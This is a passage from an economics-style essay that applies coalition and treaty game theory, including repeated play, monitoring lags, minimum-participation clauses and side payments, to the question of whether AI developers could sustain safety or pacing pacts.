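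This greatly improves the prospects for a small industry. If there are five developers, all of them can stay in a pact. With six, a pact of five achieves 80% of the possible gain. With ten, a pact of eight achieves 76%, compared with 12% for a pact of three.

A coalition of all five developers may fail to form even if it would be stable once formed. If three have already signed, each outsider gets 10.5. An outsider that joined alone would get only 9, and the last one would then get 16.5 by staying out. If both joined at once, each would get 12.5, so they have to join together. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2015), in *International environmental agreements*, study farsighted countries that can join or leave in groups and find that much larger agreements can be stable.

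A sixth developer causes a different problem. Each developer would get 18 in a pact of all six, but any of them could get 25.5 by leaving, confident that the other five would stay because a pact of five is stable. The pact of six therefore fails. Members of the pact of five get only 13.5 each, so the six would compete to be the one left out.

### How the exact numbers depend on the model

Ray and Vohra use the same payoffs but allow outsiders to form pacts of their own. Players make offers in turn, and a pact cannot change once it has formed. Everyone cooperates if the number of players is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20. Four players split into a pact of three and one player alone, six into five and one, and seven into five and two.

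The sequences match up to 8 but differ at 12. In the benchmark's single pact of 12, each member gets 72. If one member left and the other 11 split into a pact of eight and three loners, the leaver would get only 67.5, so a member that expected this would stay. But those three would do better forming their own pact, which would raise the leaver's payoff to 73.5, so the member leaves. Ray and Vohra also show that total payoffs in their model never fall below a third of what full cooperation would yield, however many players there are.

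Their loner has to be able to commit to staying out, which they suggest it could do through investments that are expensive to reverse, such as dirty factories. Zuckerberg's refusal to join a slowdown is much easier to reverse. A developer would be more convincing if it had signed long contracts for data centres and promised investors a release date.

The numbers are different in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022), which adds foresight to a model of economic growth and climate change. If countries care almost as much about the future as the present, they all cooperate when there are 1, 2, 4, 7, 13 or 24 of them. Six countries split into groups of four and two. Under the ordinary test, no coalition has more than two members, but with foresight, 195 countries form groups of 146, 44 and 4, with one left alone. The groups survive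 even if countries can renegotiate later, provided those directly affected must approve any change.

Ray and Vohra's model predicts full cooperation among three players but not four, while Vosooghi's predicts it among four but not three. The benchmark is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If indifferent members left instead of staying, the stable sizes would become 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the pact of all five would fail. Five's place among the benchmark's stable sizes is therefore not a good reason to plan a five-member pact.

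Whichever way the tie is broken, with three to ten developers the largest stable pact includes at least two-thirds of them and achieves at least half of the possible gain. Sakamoto and Traeger (2025), in *Self-enforcing Stable Sets*, do not assume that participation is binding, and they similarly find that stable climate coalitions must be large and only mildly fragmented. Osmani (2011) searched for every farsightedly stable coalition among 16 world regions in a climate-economy model, and also found considerable improvements in welfare and the environment.

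Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, find that farsighted agreements can be much larger than ordinary ones, but that some could still be changed to benefit everyone.

### Foresight in a fast market

This is a lot to expect of companies. A developer in the pact of five has to work out that a pact of four would fail but a pact of three would not, and that its rivals have reached the same conclusions. It must also know roughly what each rival gains and loses, although real developers have unequal stakes and good reasons to hide them.

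Doubt about whether a second developer would leave is enough to break the pact of five. Each member gets 12.5 by staying. A developer that leaves gets 16.5 if the other four stay together and 10.5 if one of them follows it out, so it gains on average by leaving if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the four will stay.

A delay before a second member leaves weakens a developer's incentive to stay, just as doubt about that departure does. Suppose the developer is sure that a second member will leave eventually, and cares about the next 18 months. It gains by leaving if the second departure takes more than six months, because the higher payoff then lasts long enough to make up for the lower one afterwards. A few months, which hardly matter in climate policy, are the whole lead that American AI companies have over Chinese ones, and a board could easily take that long to abandon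 a public commitment.

If one developer leaves a pacing agreement, a second is likely to follow quickly. That is unlikely in a research pact, so the limit of three applies again there. But a pacing agreement also gives new developers a chance to catch up.

A small number of developers is therefore enough for an ambitious pact in two cases. The first is an industry with no more than three developers that matter. By Gul's count, this describes the American leaders, but it leaves out everyone close behind them. The second is an industry of five or six developers who expect one departure from the pact to lead to another within a few months. In both cases, the pact has to end or admit newcomers before the followers catch up. A slowdown of a few months among the leading American labs could meet these conditions. For an open-ended slowdown, the relevant number of developers is probably closer to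 ten, so the small size of today's frontier is little reason to expect a pact to hold.

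## Repeated dealings, monitoring and minimum-participation clauses

In the benchmark, developers choose their effort only once, so nobody can respond to a breach. Repeated dealings could remove the limit of three if the others notice a breach soon enough and carry out their threats.

### The threat of collapse

Suppose the developers play the benchmark game repeatedly. They agree that each will make the jointly best effort as long as everyone else does. If anyone falls short, they will all go back to an effort of 1 permanently. Game theorists call this a grim strategy.

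With five developers, each gets 12.5 a round under the pact. A developer that secretly drops to an effort of 1 gets 20.5 in that round, a gain of 8, but only 4.5 in every round afterwards, a loss of 8 each time. For *n* developers, the one-time gain and the loss per round are both (*n* − 1)²/2.

Let *δ* be the weight on the future, meaning the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. The losses in all later rounds together are worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) times one round's loss, so breaking the pact does not pay if

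*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1/2

The threshold does not depend on the number of developers, so the threat of collapse can sustain a pact of any size. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) derives the same threshold for treaties. It adds that members can use this threat even if they know that somebody cheated but not who, because the collapse punishes everyone alike.

A pact is possible at a lower weight *δ*, but members will keep to an effort of at most 1 + 2*δ*(*n* − 1). That effort achieves a share 4*δ*(1 − *δ*) of the possible gain, which is still 75% at a weight of 0.25.

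If the required effort stays the same, extra members make compliance easier. Three developers will keep to an effort of 3 each only if the weight is at least 1/2, but for five developers 1/4 is enough, because each would lose more of the others' effort by not complying.

### How soon members must find a breach

A developer probably discounts the future mainly because the race may end. Once one company has won decisively, the others can no longer punish it by racing. So the weight a developer gives the future is the chance that the race is still going when the others detect a breach. The table uses a 10% chance each month that the race ends.

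| Months until detection | Chance the race is still open | Does the full pact hold? | Highest share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | 100% |
| 3 | 0.73 | Yes | 100% |
| 6 | 0.53 | Yes | 100% |
| 7 | 0.48 | No | 99.8% |
| 12 | 0.28 | No | 81% |
| 24 | 0.08 | No | 29% |

The full pact holds if members can detect a breach within six months, but not if detection takes seven. The difference is small in practice, because members could ask slightly less of one another and lose almost nothing. A two-year lag would be much more damaging. The 10% monthly chance is only an illustration. At 5%, members would have 13 months to find a breach, and at 20% they would have three.

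These figures are probably generous because they rest on the assumption that cheating has no effect on when the race ends or who wins it, whereas a developer would break a pacing agreement largely to improve its chances of winning. Strong commercial rivalry also raises the threshold. With six developers and *r* = 6, the weight has to be at least 0.73, so members have only three months.

Embedded evaluators, which Amodei has proposed, could shorten the lag if they report to someone outside the company they are watching. With access like an employee's, they would see which models the company is training, how it uses them internally and its test results. Monitoring computing power would show how many chips a data centre is running and for how long, but not what they are computing, so it could miss a breach that relied on better algorithms. The lag also includes the time the other members need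 to agree that a breach has happened.

Inspectors also miss some breaches. If they catch a breach with probability *p*, and the breaches they miss never come to light, Harstad's extension of the model implies that the weight must be at least 1/(1 + *p*). If they miss half of all breaches, the weight must be at least two-thirds, and members have three months instead of six. A research pact could be harder to police than a pacing agreement in this respect, because others might never learn that a developer had withheld its best findings.

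*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) reports that democratic countries have signed hundreds of environmental agreements in recent decades, most of which have no effective monitoring or enforcement.

A pact can also make cheating less tempting. Harstad argues that a climate treaty may have to limit investment in equipment such as oil-drilling technology, because a country that owns it gains more from breaking its promise. Among AI developers, the equivalent would be a limit on building data centres, because a company with idle chips could break a pacing agreement immediately.

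### Why the others might forgive

The weakness of a grim strategy is that the punishment hurts everyone. After a breach, the five developers would each get 4.5 a round forever, although they could each get 12.5 by agreeing to start again. Nothing prevents them from doing so, and a developer that expects the others to forgive it has little reason to comply.

Members could instead threaten to suspend the pact temporarily. The suspension would have to last longer than the breach went unnoticed, because if the two were equally long, the cheat would lose no more than it had gained, and would lose it later. If members find a breach after three months, for example, a six-month suspension deters cheating but a three-month one does not. Members would still be tempted to end the suspension early.

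Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks which agreements would survive this temptation. He requires that the countries responsible for punishing a breach not prefer to forgive it. Under the best strategy he finds, Getting-Even, a country that broke the agreement has to cooperate for a round while the others do not, and then everyone resumes cooperating. The others get a free ride in that round, which gives them some reason to insist on the punishment.

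That reason becomes weaker as the number of countries grows. Take the all-or-nothing contributions of Barrett's earlier ten-country example, each costing *c* and worth 1 to every country. While they punish, the others each get 1 from the single contribution. If they forgave the breach, all *N* countries would contribute and each would get *N* − *c*. They will therefore punish only if

*N* ≤ *c* + 1

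When a contribution costs 1.5, only two countries can sustain full cooperation. In one of Barrett's examples, a contribution costs 149 and 150 countries can sustain it, but each ends up only 1 better off, which is the paradox of cooperation again.

In the benchmark, Getting-Even again limits the pact to three developers. During punishment, the cheat makes the full effort of *n* while the others drop to 1, and each of the others gets 2*n* − 1.5. Each would get *n²*/2 by forgiving the cheat. They prefer to punish only if (*n* − 1)(*n* − 3) ≤ 0, the same condition that limited the size of the pact when developers chose once. With five developers, each of the others would get 8.5 by punishing and 12.5 by forgiving.

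A milder penalty can do better, because benchmark developers can vary their effort. Suppose the cheat has to make an effort of 6.5 for one round while the other four ease off to 2. The four then get 12.5 each, so they have no reason to waive the penalty. The cheat will accept it if the weight on the future is at least 0.79, which at the 10% rate requires detecting the cheating within two months. In a pacing agreement, the cheat would pause while its rivals caught up. The scheme fails a stricter test that Barrett also applies, because the four would do better still by easing off only to 4, and a cheat facing such a mild response would refuse to make amends.

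Barrett also finds that, with the payoffs above, the limit on full cooperation would be the same if countries always kept the agreements they signed. Any threat that would stop a country from leaving openly would also stop it from cheating, so he concludes that the real constraint is getting countries to join. By this reasoning, even perfect evaluators would not make a large pact possible.

He warns against applying the theory to firms without care. Where the law allows firms to cooperate, courts can enforce their contracts. Where it does not, firms may be unable to negotiate openly, so the assumption that they would renegotiate is less convincing. Antitrust law could therefore make a threat to abandon a pacing agreement more credible, since the developers would find it legally risky to meet and restore it, although the original agreement would have been just as risky to make.

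### All five or nothing

Under a minimum-participation clause, a pact takes effect only if at least *k* developers join. If there are five developers and *k* is 5, each gets 12.5 when all sign and 4.5 when anyone refuses. Every developer must sign for the pact to take effect, so nobody can free ride by staying out.

The clause may be a bluff. If one developer refused to join, the other four could drop the clause and sign anyway. They would then get 9 each, instead of 4.5 with no pact, and the one that refused would get 16.5. A developer that expects this will refuse. The same problem affects any clause in the benchmark that requires more than two members, because even a pact of two is better for its members than no pact.

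Strong rivalry can make a minimum-participation clause believable. With six developers and *r* = 6, the members of a three-developer pact would not restrain themselves, so a clause requiring four members only describes what would happen anyway. The company quoted on Lawfare has adopted a similar condition on its own. Fairness may also help, since most groups in Kosfeld's experiment refused to go ahead with three members out of four.

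Barrett notes that most treaties attract more parties than their minimum-participation clauses require. He therefore suspects that these clauses usually help countries coordinate and do little to deter free riding.

A clause that requires every developer to join lets any one of them block the pact. Suppose each of the five developers has a 10% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as a chief executive who rejects the whole idea. All five would then sign only 59% of the time. If the clause required four, at least four would be willing 92% of the time. One developer would free ride, so the pact would achieve 75% of the possible gain when it formed. Allowing for failures, the average would be 69%, compared with 59% if all five were required. If the chance of refusal were only 5%, requiring all five would be slightly better.

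Treaties have used both all-or-nothing rules and lower thresholds for coming into force. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has an all-or-nothing rule and had still not come into force decades after it opened for signature in 1996. The Kyoto Protocol could start without the United States because it needed ratification by only 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

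### Waiting for the missing developer

The four developers might have good reason to wait if they believe the fifth will join later. Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, study countries that can sign one long-term agreement, now or in any later period. If too few countries take part, those that do can sign a smaller agreement or wait a period and try again.

For four benchmark developers, signing now brings 9 in every round. Waiting brings 4.5 in this round and, if the fifth then joins, 12.5 in every later one. They do better to wait if

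4.5·(1 − *δ*) + 12.5·*δ* > 9

which holds when the weight on the future is above 0.56. At the 10% monthly rate, they would have to expect new talks within five months. The fifth developer cannot gain by staying out in that case, because it would only get 4.5 for a round and then face the same choice. Chander made a similar argument for a temporary break-up, but here the developers have not yet signed anything and do not need to dissolve a working pact.

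The drawback is that the result depends on what everyone expects. If the four expected only four to turn up again next time, they would sign at once, and the fifth would be right to stay out. Kováč and Schmidt's simplest version also uses all-or-nothing contributions. With ten countries, a cost of 1.5 and a weight of 0.9, a pact can have any number of members from two to ten, instead of only two.

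In another version of the model, countries do not know in advance who would be left out of the next agreement. A member of a small pact then has another reason not to sign, since it might be one of the free riders next time. For ten countries with the benchmark's payoffs and a weight of 0.6, a pact could have six, seven or eight members and would achieve between 48% and 76% of the possible gain, compared with 12% for a pact of three.

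Kováč and Schmidt assume that the agreement binds its members once they sign. Under current antitrust law, developers probably could not make a pacing agreement binding. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how a large pact could start than how it would survive.

### How long to commit

Members who are waiting for another country to join can also sign a short agreement. As in Harstad's model of climate treaties, a short agreement lowers investment, which gives the missing country a reason to join. *Participation and duration of environmental agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) finds that under some conditions even full cooperation is possible this way.

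Harstad's later chapter shows that the conditions are narrow. The members must actually prefer the short agreement, and the country that stayed out must lose enough from it. The maximum size of the coalition depends on how steeply the cost of green technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy. With a weight of 0.9, his formulas allow up to 21 countries if the two costs rise equally fast, six if the cost of technology rises one and a half times as fast, and three if it rises three times as fast.

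The best length for an agreement also depends on how much the members expect to learn. A long agreement encourages investment, but it fixes limits that may turn out to be wrong. Pacing agreements between AI developers should therefore be short, because the developers do not know which capabilities will prove dangerous and the group of leading developers changes within months.

An agreement can also keep its terms up to date without expiring. Harstad describes one that starts with very strict limits and stays in force while members negotiate looser ones. Countries that have invested can tolerate the strict limits, so they bargain from a stronger position, which encourages everyone to invest. A pacing agreement could likewise forbid training runs above a certain size until members agreed to raise the limit. Developers that had done the necessary safety work would have more to offer in those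 talks and less to fear if the talks failed. Harstad notes that such an arrangement can look to outsiders like a series of broken promises, because members keep allowing themselves more than they first agreed.

### Agreements that any member can reopen

*Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) drops the assumption that countries can bind themselves. At the start of each period, any country can reopen the talks, which then produce one of the possible stable coalitions at random. Small coalitions soon break up because their members hope to be free riders next time. A large coalition can last because a member that reopened the talks might end up in a small one.

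Their example has 15 countries with quadratic costs like the benchmark's. If the weight on the future is below 0.588, the talks produce only pacts of three. At a weight of 0.7, the talks can also produce a lasting pact of five, six or seven countries. Above 0.861, a pact of all 15 can last. With only five countries, the threshold for a pact that includes them all is 0.53 by their formula.

Success also depends on what countries expect from new talks. At a weight of 0.7, a pact of seven is possible only if countries think a new round of talks has about an 11% chance of producing one. If they thought the chance was much higher, members would reopen the talks hoping to free-ride, and if they thought it was much lower, they would settle for a smaller pact. Karp and Sakamoto call this "sober optimism".

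The model suits slow problems better than fast ones. With an 11% chance of success each round, developers would need nine rounds on average to reach the pact of seven. If the weight of 0.7 is the chance that the AI race is still open at the next round, they would reach the pact before the race was decided only about 29% of the time.

Frequent renegotiation also limits what members can promise to outsiders. Miller and Watson's preliminary paper *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (2025) studies a fixed group of insiders who meet regularly and try to influence outsiders. Insiders can reward or punish one another in later periods because they can shift the gains between themselves without reducing the total. An outsider takes no part in the next negotiation, so the insiders would drop any reward they had promised it for past behaviour. If they renegotiate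 every period, they have to reward the outsider in the same period as the behaviour.

The outsider then does more than an identical insider. In the example of two insiders and one outsider, if all three care enough about the future, each insider makes twice the effort it would make alone, and the outsider makes three times the effort. The insiders choose their own effort to benefit the two of them, but a payment to the outsider only has to cover the cost of its extra effort minus its own benefit from that effort. The insiders still end up better off than the outsider, which reverses the benchmark's result that outsiders do best.

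In a safety pact, Meta or a Chinese lab should give little weight to a promise of better treatment next year in return for restraint now. Quarterly payments would be more convincing if the members could trust one another to keep paying.

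## Side payments between developers

A side payment is money or something else of value, such as computing power, that one developer gives another for joining a pact or staying in it. If developers are identical, side payments cannot enlarge the pact unless some members are bound to keep paying. Side payments work better when one or two developers have much more to gain from safety than the rest.

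### Why identical developers cannot pay one another to stay

Eyckmans and Finus call a coalition potentially internally stable if its worth is at least the sum of what each member would get if it alone left. Members can divide the proceeds so that nobody wants to leave if the coalition passes this test, but not if it fails. The table applies the test to five benchmark developers.

| Size of the pact | Worth of the pact | Sum of what members would get by leaving | Surplus or shortfall |
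|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 36 | 42 | −6 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 82.5 | −20 |

In a pact of four, each member gets 9 but would get 10.5 by leaving. Paying one member an extra 1.5 would keep it in, but the money would have to come from the other members, who already want to leave. Side payments between members therefore do not raise the limit of three.

A government or a charity could make up the shortfall. Keeping all five developers in the pact would cost it 20 per round, and total effort would rise from 11 with a pact of three developers to 25.

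### Members who are bound to pay

*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) showed that a coalition can pay for its own expansion, possibly until it includes every country, but only with some form of commitment.

Suppose three of the five developers are bound to stay in the pact and to pay the other two to join. Each of those two would get 12.5 as a member and 16.5 as the only outsider, so each needs a payment of 4. The three payers split the total of 8 equally and keep 9.83 each. All five developers are better off than in an unpaid pact of three, where each member gets 6.5.

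But each payer would gain by reneging. If it stayed in the pact but withheld its payment of 2.67, it would get 12.5, at least until the recipients noticed. If it left and the others kept to the pact, it would get 16.5.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, accept that such an agreement is only partially self-enforcing. Finus is harsher, saying that the result follows almost trivially from assuming that some countries are committed, and that this assumption does not fit the idea of a self-enforcing treaty.

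*Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment* (Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 1993) assumes that environmentally conscious countries can commit themselves and then pay less conscious ones to join. Even a developer whose founders care a great deal about safety might not be able to commit itself in this way, because founders can leave and investors can change their minds.

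A contract would make side payments more reliable. A court could enforce a contract that required three developers to pay for joint research for five years, but probably not one that required them to pay for delay, so a pacing agreement would have to rely on the payers' goodwill.

### When some developers have more at stake

Developers may value safety very differently. A developer with large revenues has more to lose if a disaster shuts down the industry, and one whose leaders fear a catastrophe may value safety far beyond its effect on profit. A developer with a lot at stake can afford to pay for others' safety efforts, and it has less to gain by leaving the pact, which would achieve much less without it.

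The benchmark shows how unequal the stakes have to be. Let *xᵢ* be developer *i*'s share of the members' combined benefit from a unit of effort, so that the shares add up to 1. Costs are still *q²/2* for everyone. In a pact of *s* members, each makes an effort of 1, and the pact's worth is *s* − *s*/2 = *s*/2. (Members get the same benefit from outsiders' effort whether they stay or leave, so it cancels out.)

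If developer *i* leaves, the other *s* − 1 members reduce their effort to 1 − *xᵢ* each, and *i* makes an effort of *xᵢ*. The leaver then gets

(*s* − 1)·*xᵢ*·(1 − *xᵢ*) + *xᵢ²*/2

Let *H* be the sum of the squared shares. Adding up what every member would get by leaving gives (*s* − 1)(1 − *H*) + *H*/2. The pact can afford to pay this if

*H* ≥ (*s* − 2) / (2*s* − 3)

*H* is the measure antitrust authorities use for market concentration. If all stakes are equal, *H* is 1/*s*, and the condition again gives a limit of three. The table shows how large one developer's stake has to be if the other members' stakes are all equal.

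| Members | Minimum *H* | Share the largest developer needs | Its stake compared with each other member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 59% | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.43 | 63% | 7 times |
| 6 | 0.44 | 65% | 9 times |
| 10 | 0.47 | 68% | 19 times |

A pact of four would also work with two large developers. Shares of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% give an *H* of 0.41, which is just high enough.

Suppose there are four developers, one with a stake of 0.6 and three with stakes of 0.133. (Multiplying the payoffs in this example by 16 makes them comparable with those of four identical developers.)

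| | High-stake developer | Each low-stake developer |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Pact of four, before payments | 1.90 | 0.03 |
| Leaving the pact alone | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pact of four, after payments | 0.93 | 0.36 |

Without payments, no pact that included the high-stake developer would last, because its partners would have to work much harder for a benefit they hardly value. If the high-stake developer pays each partner about 0.32, all four stay and achieve the full possible gain. It gives up about half of its payoff but still does more than twice as well as it would without a pact.

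The arrangement only just works. If the largest stake were 0.58 instead of 0.6 and the others were still equal, *H* would fall below 0.40 and no payments could sustain the pact. The payments would also be awkward to explain in public, since they would go to the developers that care least about safety.

### Dividing the proceeds

A pact that passes the test may still fail, because its members may divide the proceeds badly. In an example by Eyckmans and Finus, a coalition of three players is worth 9. Player A would get 3⅓ by leaving, B would get 2⅓ and C would get 1. These add up to 6⅔, so the coalition has enough to keep all three. But if they split the 9 equally, each gets 3, and A leaves because it would get more outside.

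Their solution gives each member what it would get by leaving, plus some share of whatever remains. The way members divide the remainder doesn't affect which coalitions are stable, so they can bargain over it without endangering the pact. When spillovers are positive, the rule also stabilises the coalition with the highest total payoff among those that payments could hold together. In the example, that is the coalition of three, which achieves 75.5% of what all four players could, compared with 45.3% at best under the more familiar rules.

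The rule can only divide what a coalition is worth. The coalition of all four is worth 17⅔, but its members would need 18⅔ to stay, so the rule cannot make it stable. Eyckmans and Finus also report that, in a climate model with six world regions, the largest stable coalitions under their rule have four members.

Hans-Peter Weikard proposed a similar rule for cartels in 2009. Matthew McGinty had used one in a 2007 model of environmental treaties, in which members with a higher ratio of benefits to costs receive more of the surplus. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) applied McGinty's model to space debris. In this version, twelve spacefaring nations, modeled on real launch records, decide how many of their old satellites to remove from orbit.

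Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 are stable with payments. The best of these achieves 46% of the removals that full cooperation would, compared with about 19% without a treaty. Three of its six members are the smallest nations, which together account for less than 2% of launches, so the coalition is mostly an agreement among its three largest members.

Low-stake members can also add little when restraint is expensive for them, as in the model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw. The low-stake developers in the benchmark example are more useful because they have the same costs as everyone else. They supply three-quarters of the pact's effort.

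Grabisch and colleagues divide the proceeds differently. In their example, pollution harms three of four countries, which join or leave a coalition one at a time. Once the coalition stops changing, each country receives what its arrivals and departures added to the coalition's worth. Only coalitions of two countries last. Countries decide whether to join based on their payoffs before the sharing, so the payments don't influence membership.

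Their figures suggest that earlier payments would have helped. The country that pollution does not harm gets 3.61 in a coalition with two of the others and 4.5 outside it. Its two partners would each lose 0.57 if they left, so together they could pay it the 0.89 it gives up by joining. Total emissions would then be 13.3, compared with 14.4 under a coalition of two.

Grabisch and colleagues also consider a cost of leaving, such as damage to a country's reputation. A cost of 1.424 makes the coalition of all four countries stable. By the same figures, a cost of about 0.3 would be enough if the members also made the right side payments. Developers could create such a cost by each paying a deposit that they lose if they leave, although a deposit gives nobody a reason to sign. Even with the higher cost, the coalition of all four countries forms only 19% of the time, because a pair usually forms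 first and the other countries don't want to join it.

### What developers could pay with

The table sets out the main forms that payments between AI developers could take.

| Payment | Who pays whom | When | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grants | A leader gives a follower computing power | Monthly | Logs showing that the chips did safety work |
| Revenue sharing | Members that win customers during a delay pay those that lose them | Quarterly | Audited accounts |
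| Exchange of shares | Owners of each member swap shares with the others | Once, at signing | A register of owners |
| Joint safety fund | All members pay in, and the fund pays those with extra costs | In instalments | Evaluators' reports on the work |
| Windfall clause | The winner of the race pays the public or the other members | Once profits pass an agreed level | Audited profits |
| Assist clause | A follower gives its staff and computing power to the leader | When the leader is close to AGI | Evidence of how close it is |

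Finus notes that payments in kind are harder to misuse than money, because a government that receives a filter for a power station cannot easily spend it on something else. Computing power is an exception. Suppose a follower already uses 10,000 chips for safety research and receives 10,000 more for the same purpose. It can move the old research to the new chips and use its original chips to train a more capable model. The new chips' logs would be accurate, but the grant would have sped up the race. To prevent this, the leader would have to require the follower to keep using its original chips for safety research, and would need evaluators who could see all the follower's chips.

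Revenue sharing makes it less tempting to break a pacing agreement. If members pooled half the revenue from customers who switched developers, a member that cheated would keep only half of what it took from the others. But outsiders would not have to share their gains. Members would also have to agree on which customers had switched because of the agreed delay, and would struggle to distinguish their arrangement from an ordinary cartel.

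Exchanging shares changes each company's incentives. Suppose the owners of five benchmark developers swapped shares until they held 60% of their own company and 10% of each of the others. Each company's owners would then bear only 60% of the cost of its effort and receive part of the benefit to its rivals. Each company would choose an effort of 1.67 without having promised to, which achieves 31% of the possible gain. The swap requires no continuing payments, but its effect disappears if the owners later sell their new shares. Shares also pass on only profits, so the swap would not make anyone care more about harm to the public. Antitrust authorities would probably object because it also weakens price competition.

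The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a close precedent for a joint safety fund. Industrialised countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries meet their obligations. When Finus reviewed it in 2004, about 12–16% of contributions were outstanding each year. Transfers often arrived late, and some donors had given promissory notes instead of cash. Each donor benefits from the fund whether or not it pays its own share, so donors also have an incentive to free-ride. Finus knew of no treaty that punished them for doing so.

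That fund covers only the extra cost of complying, so most recipients just break even compared with having no treaty. Payments set that way would not be enough to hold a safety pact together. In the example with unequal stakes, each low-stake developer needs 0.09 to be as well off as it would be without a pact, but 0.32 to make staying better than leaving.

Finus suggests paying in small instalments, so that neither side can lose much before it notices a breach, and suspending payments to anyone who breaks the agreement. Suspension is a credible threat because donors save money by carrying it out, but it cannot be used against a donor.

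The OpenAI Foundation already funds technical work on reducing AI's risks through its AI Resilience programme. This funding is philanthropic and does not buy any commitment from a rival developer.

### Sharing a windfall

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company that signs one promises to give away part of its income if AI ever makes the company a sizeable fraction of the world economy. It signs long before anyone knows which developer will win, and the promise has a low expected cost because such an outcome looks unlikely at that point.

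If the money goes to the public, the clause is not a side payment, because developers receive nothing for joining. It could still slow a race by making victory less valuable. In the earlier example, where any one of six developers could cause a disaster, two careless rivals were enough to make the other four race, because each of the four expected to gain 2 and lose 1.47 from racing. A clause that took 27% of the gain would make those four careful again. Paying the money to the members that had held back would also compensate them for losing, but they would have to survive until the winner paid.

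The main weakness is that the payment falls due when the winner is richest and best able to avoid it. The winner could move its profits to a company that had not signed, spend them on more data centres, or persuade a government to cancel the obligation.

OpenAI's profit cap suggests that such a promise may not last even that long. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that OpenAI limited Microsoft's share of future profits to 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024, new investors provided $6.6 billion on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure without such caps. A year later, OpenAI agreed on a new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its foundation now owns about a quarter of the company, which gives it a share of any windfall. But OpenAI dropped the cap as soon as it became an obstacle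 to raising money, long before there was a windfall to share.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most generous offer any leading developer has made to a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with details decided case by case.

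Such a promise could be valuable. In the same disaster example, two careless developers have a 51% chance of causing a catastrophe between them. If one gave up the race to help the other, the risk would fall to 30%, even if the remaining developer became no more careful.

But the clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values and how close it is to success. A rival that wanted help would have reason to exaggerate its progress, and OpenAI would have reason to doubt it. The charter also offers OpenAI's investors nothing in return for giving up the race. The leader could compensate them with shares, but the companies would have to arrange this while both still thought they might win. If several developers made the same promise, being first would bring even greater rewards, which could speed up the race before the clause was triggered.

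OpenAI appears to have abandoned the idea without formally withdrawing it. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles no longer include a promise to step aside. Altman had written that month that the answer to the temptations of AGI was to share the technology widely so that no one controlled it, which is hard to reconcile with helping one project win. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June.

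On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards but also argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power. Other developers should therefore not rely on the assist clause.

### Holding out for payment

Expected payments can discourage developers from signing early. Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider made this objection to side payments in environmental agreements in 1997. If countries expect a coalition to pay those that have not joined, they have less reason to commit, and total emissions can end up higher than without payments.

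The same thing can happen among five benchmark developers. Suppose each developer decides whether to commit, and those that commit then pay for whichever pact suits them best.

| Developers that commit | Pact they choose | What each of them keeps | Average for the others | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All five, with two paid | 9.83 | 16.5 | 100% |
| 2 | Four, with two paid | 7.5 | 12.5 | 75% |
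| 1 | Three, with nobody paid | 6.5 | 8.5 | 45% |
| None | Three, with nobody paid | – | 8.1 | 45% |

If three developers are about to commit, each can expect 12.5 by holding back and 9.83 by committing. If two are about to commit, the figures are 8.5 and 7.5, and if only one is, they are 8.1 and 6.5. Nobody commits, so the payments make no difference in this example, and the result is the same unpaid pact of three as before.

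A pact could try to avoid this by offering less to developers that sign late. The lower offer would not be credible, because once the early members had committed, they would still gain by paying latecomers the full amount.

Developers could also misstate how much they care about safety. In the example with unequal stakes, a low-stake developer that claimed a stake of 0.1 instead of 0.133 would receive 0.35 instead of 0.32. Its overall payoff would rise by about 11%, and the pact's members would do less safety work because they would underestimate the benefit. Zuckerberg's public statements that a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary could be sincere, but a developer hoping for payment would make similar statements.

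A more dangerous tactic is to threaten to race. If the leaders paid a follower to cancel a large training run, others might plan large runs just to be paid to cancel them. The Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for funding emission cuts in developing countries, had this problem. Some chemical factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as waste. Researchers found that some produced more of it while they could earn credits, and the European Union stopped accepting those credits in 2013.

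Members could pay a developer only for restraint compared with what it was doing before the talks began, but that baseline would soon be out of date. Paying only for completed safety work is safer, though it suits a research pact better than a pacing agreement.

Payments might also attract new developers. With a sixth developer in the benchmark, bringing everyone in would require three committed members to pay 7.5 to each of the three others, or 22.5 in total instead of 8. They would do better to stop at five members. A rule limiting payments to developers already at the frontier on a certain date would exclude companies founded to collect the money, but it would also exclude a real newcomer, which might be the developer that members most needed to slow down.

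## Tying the pact to other benefits and to penalties for outsiders

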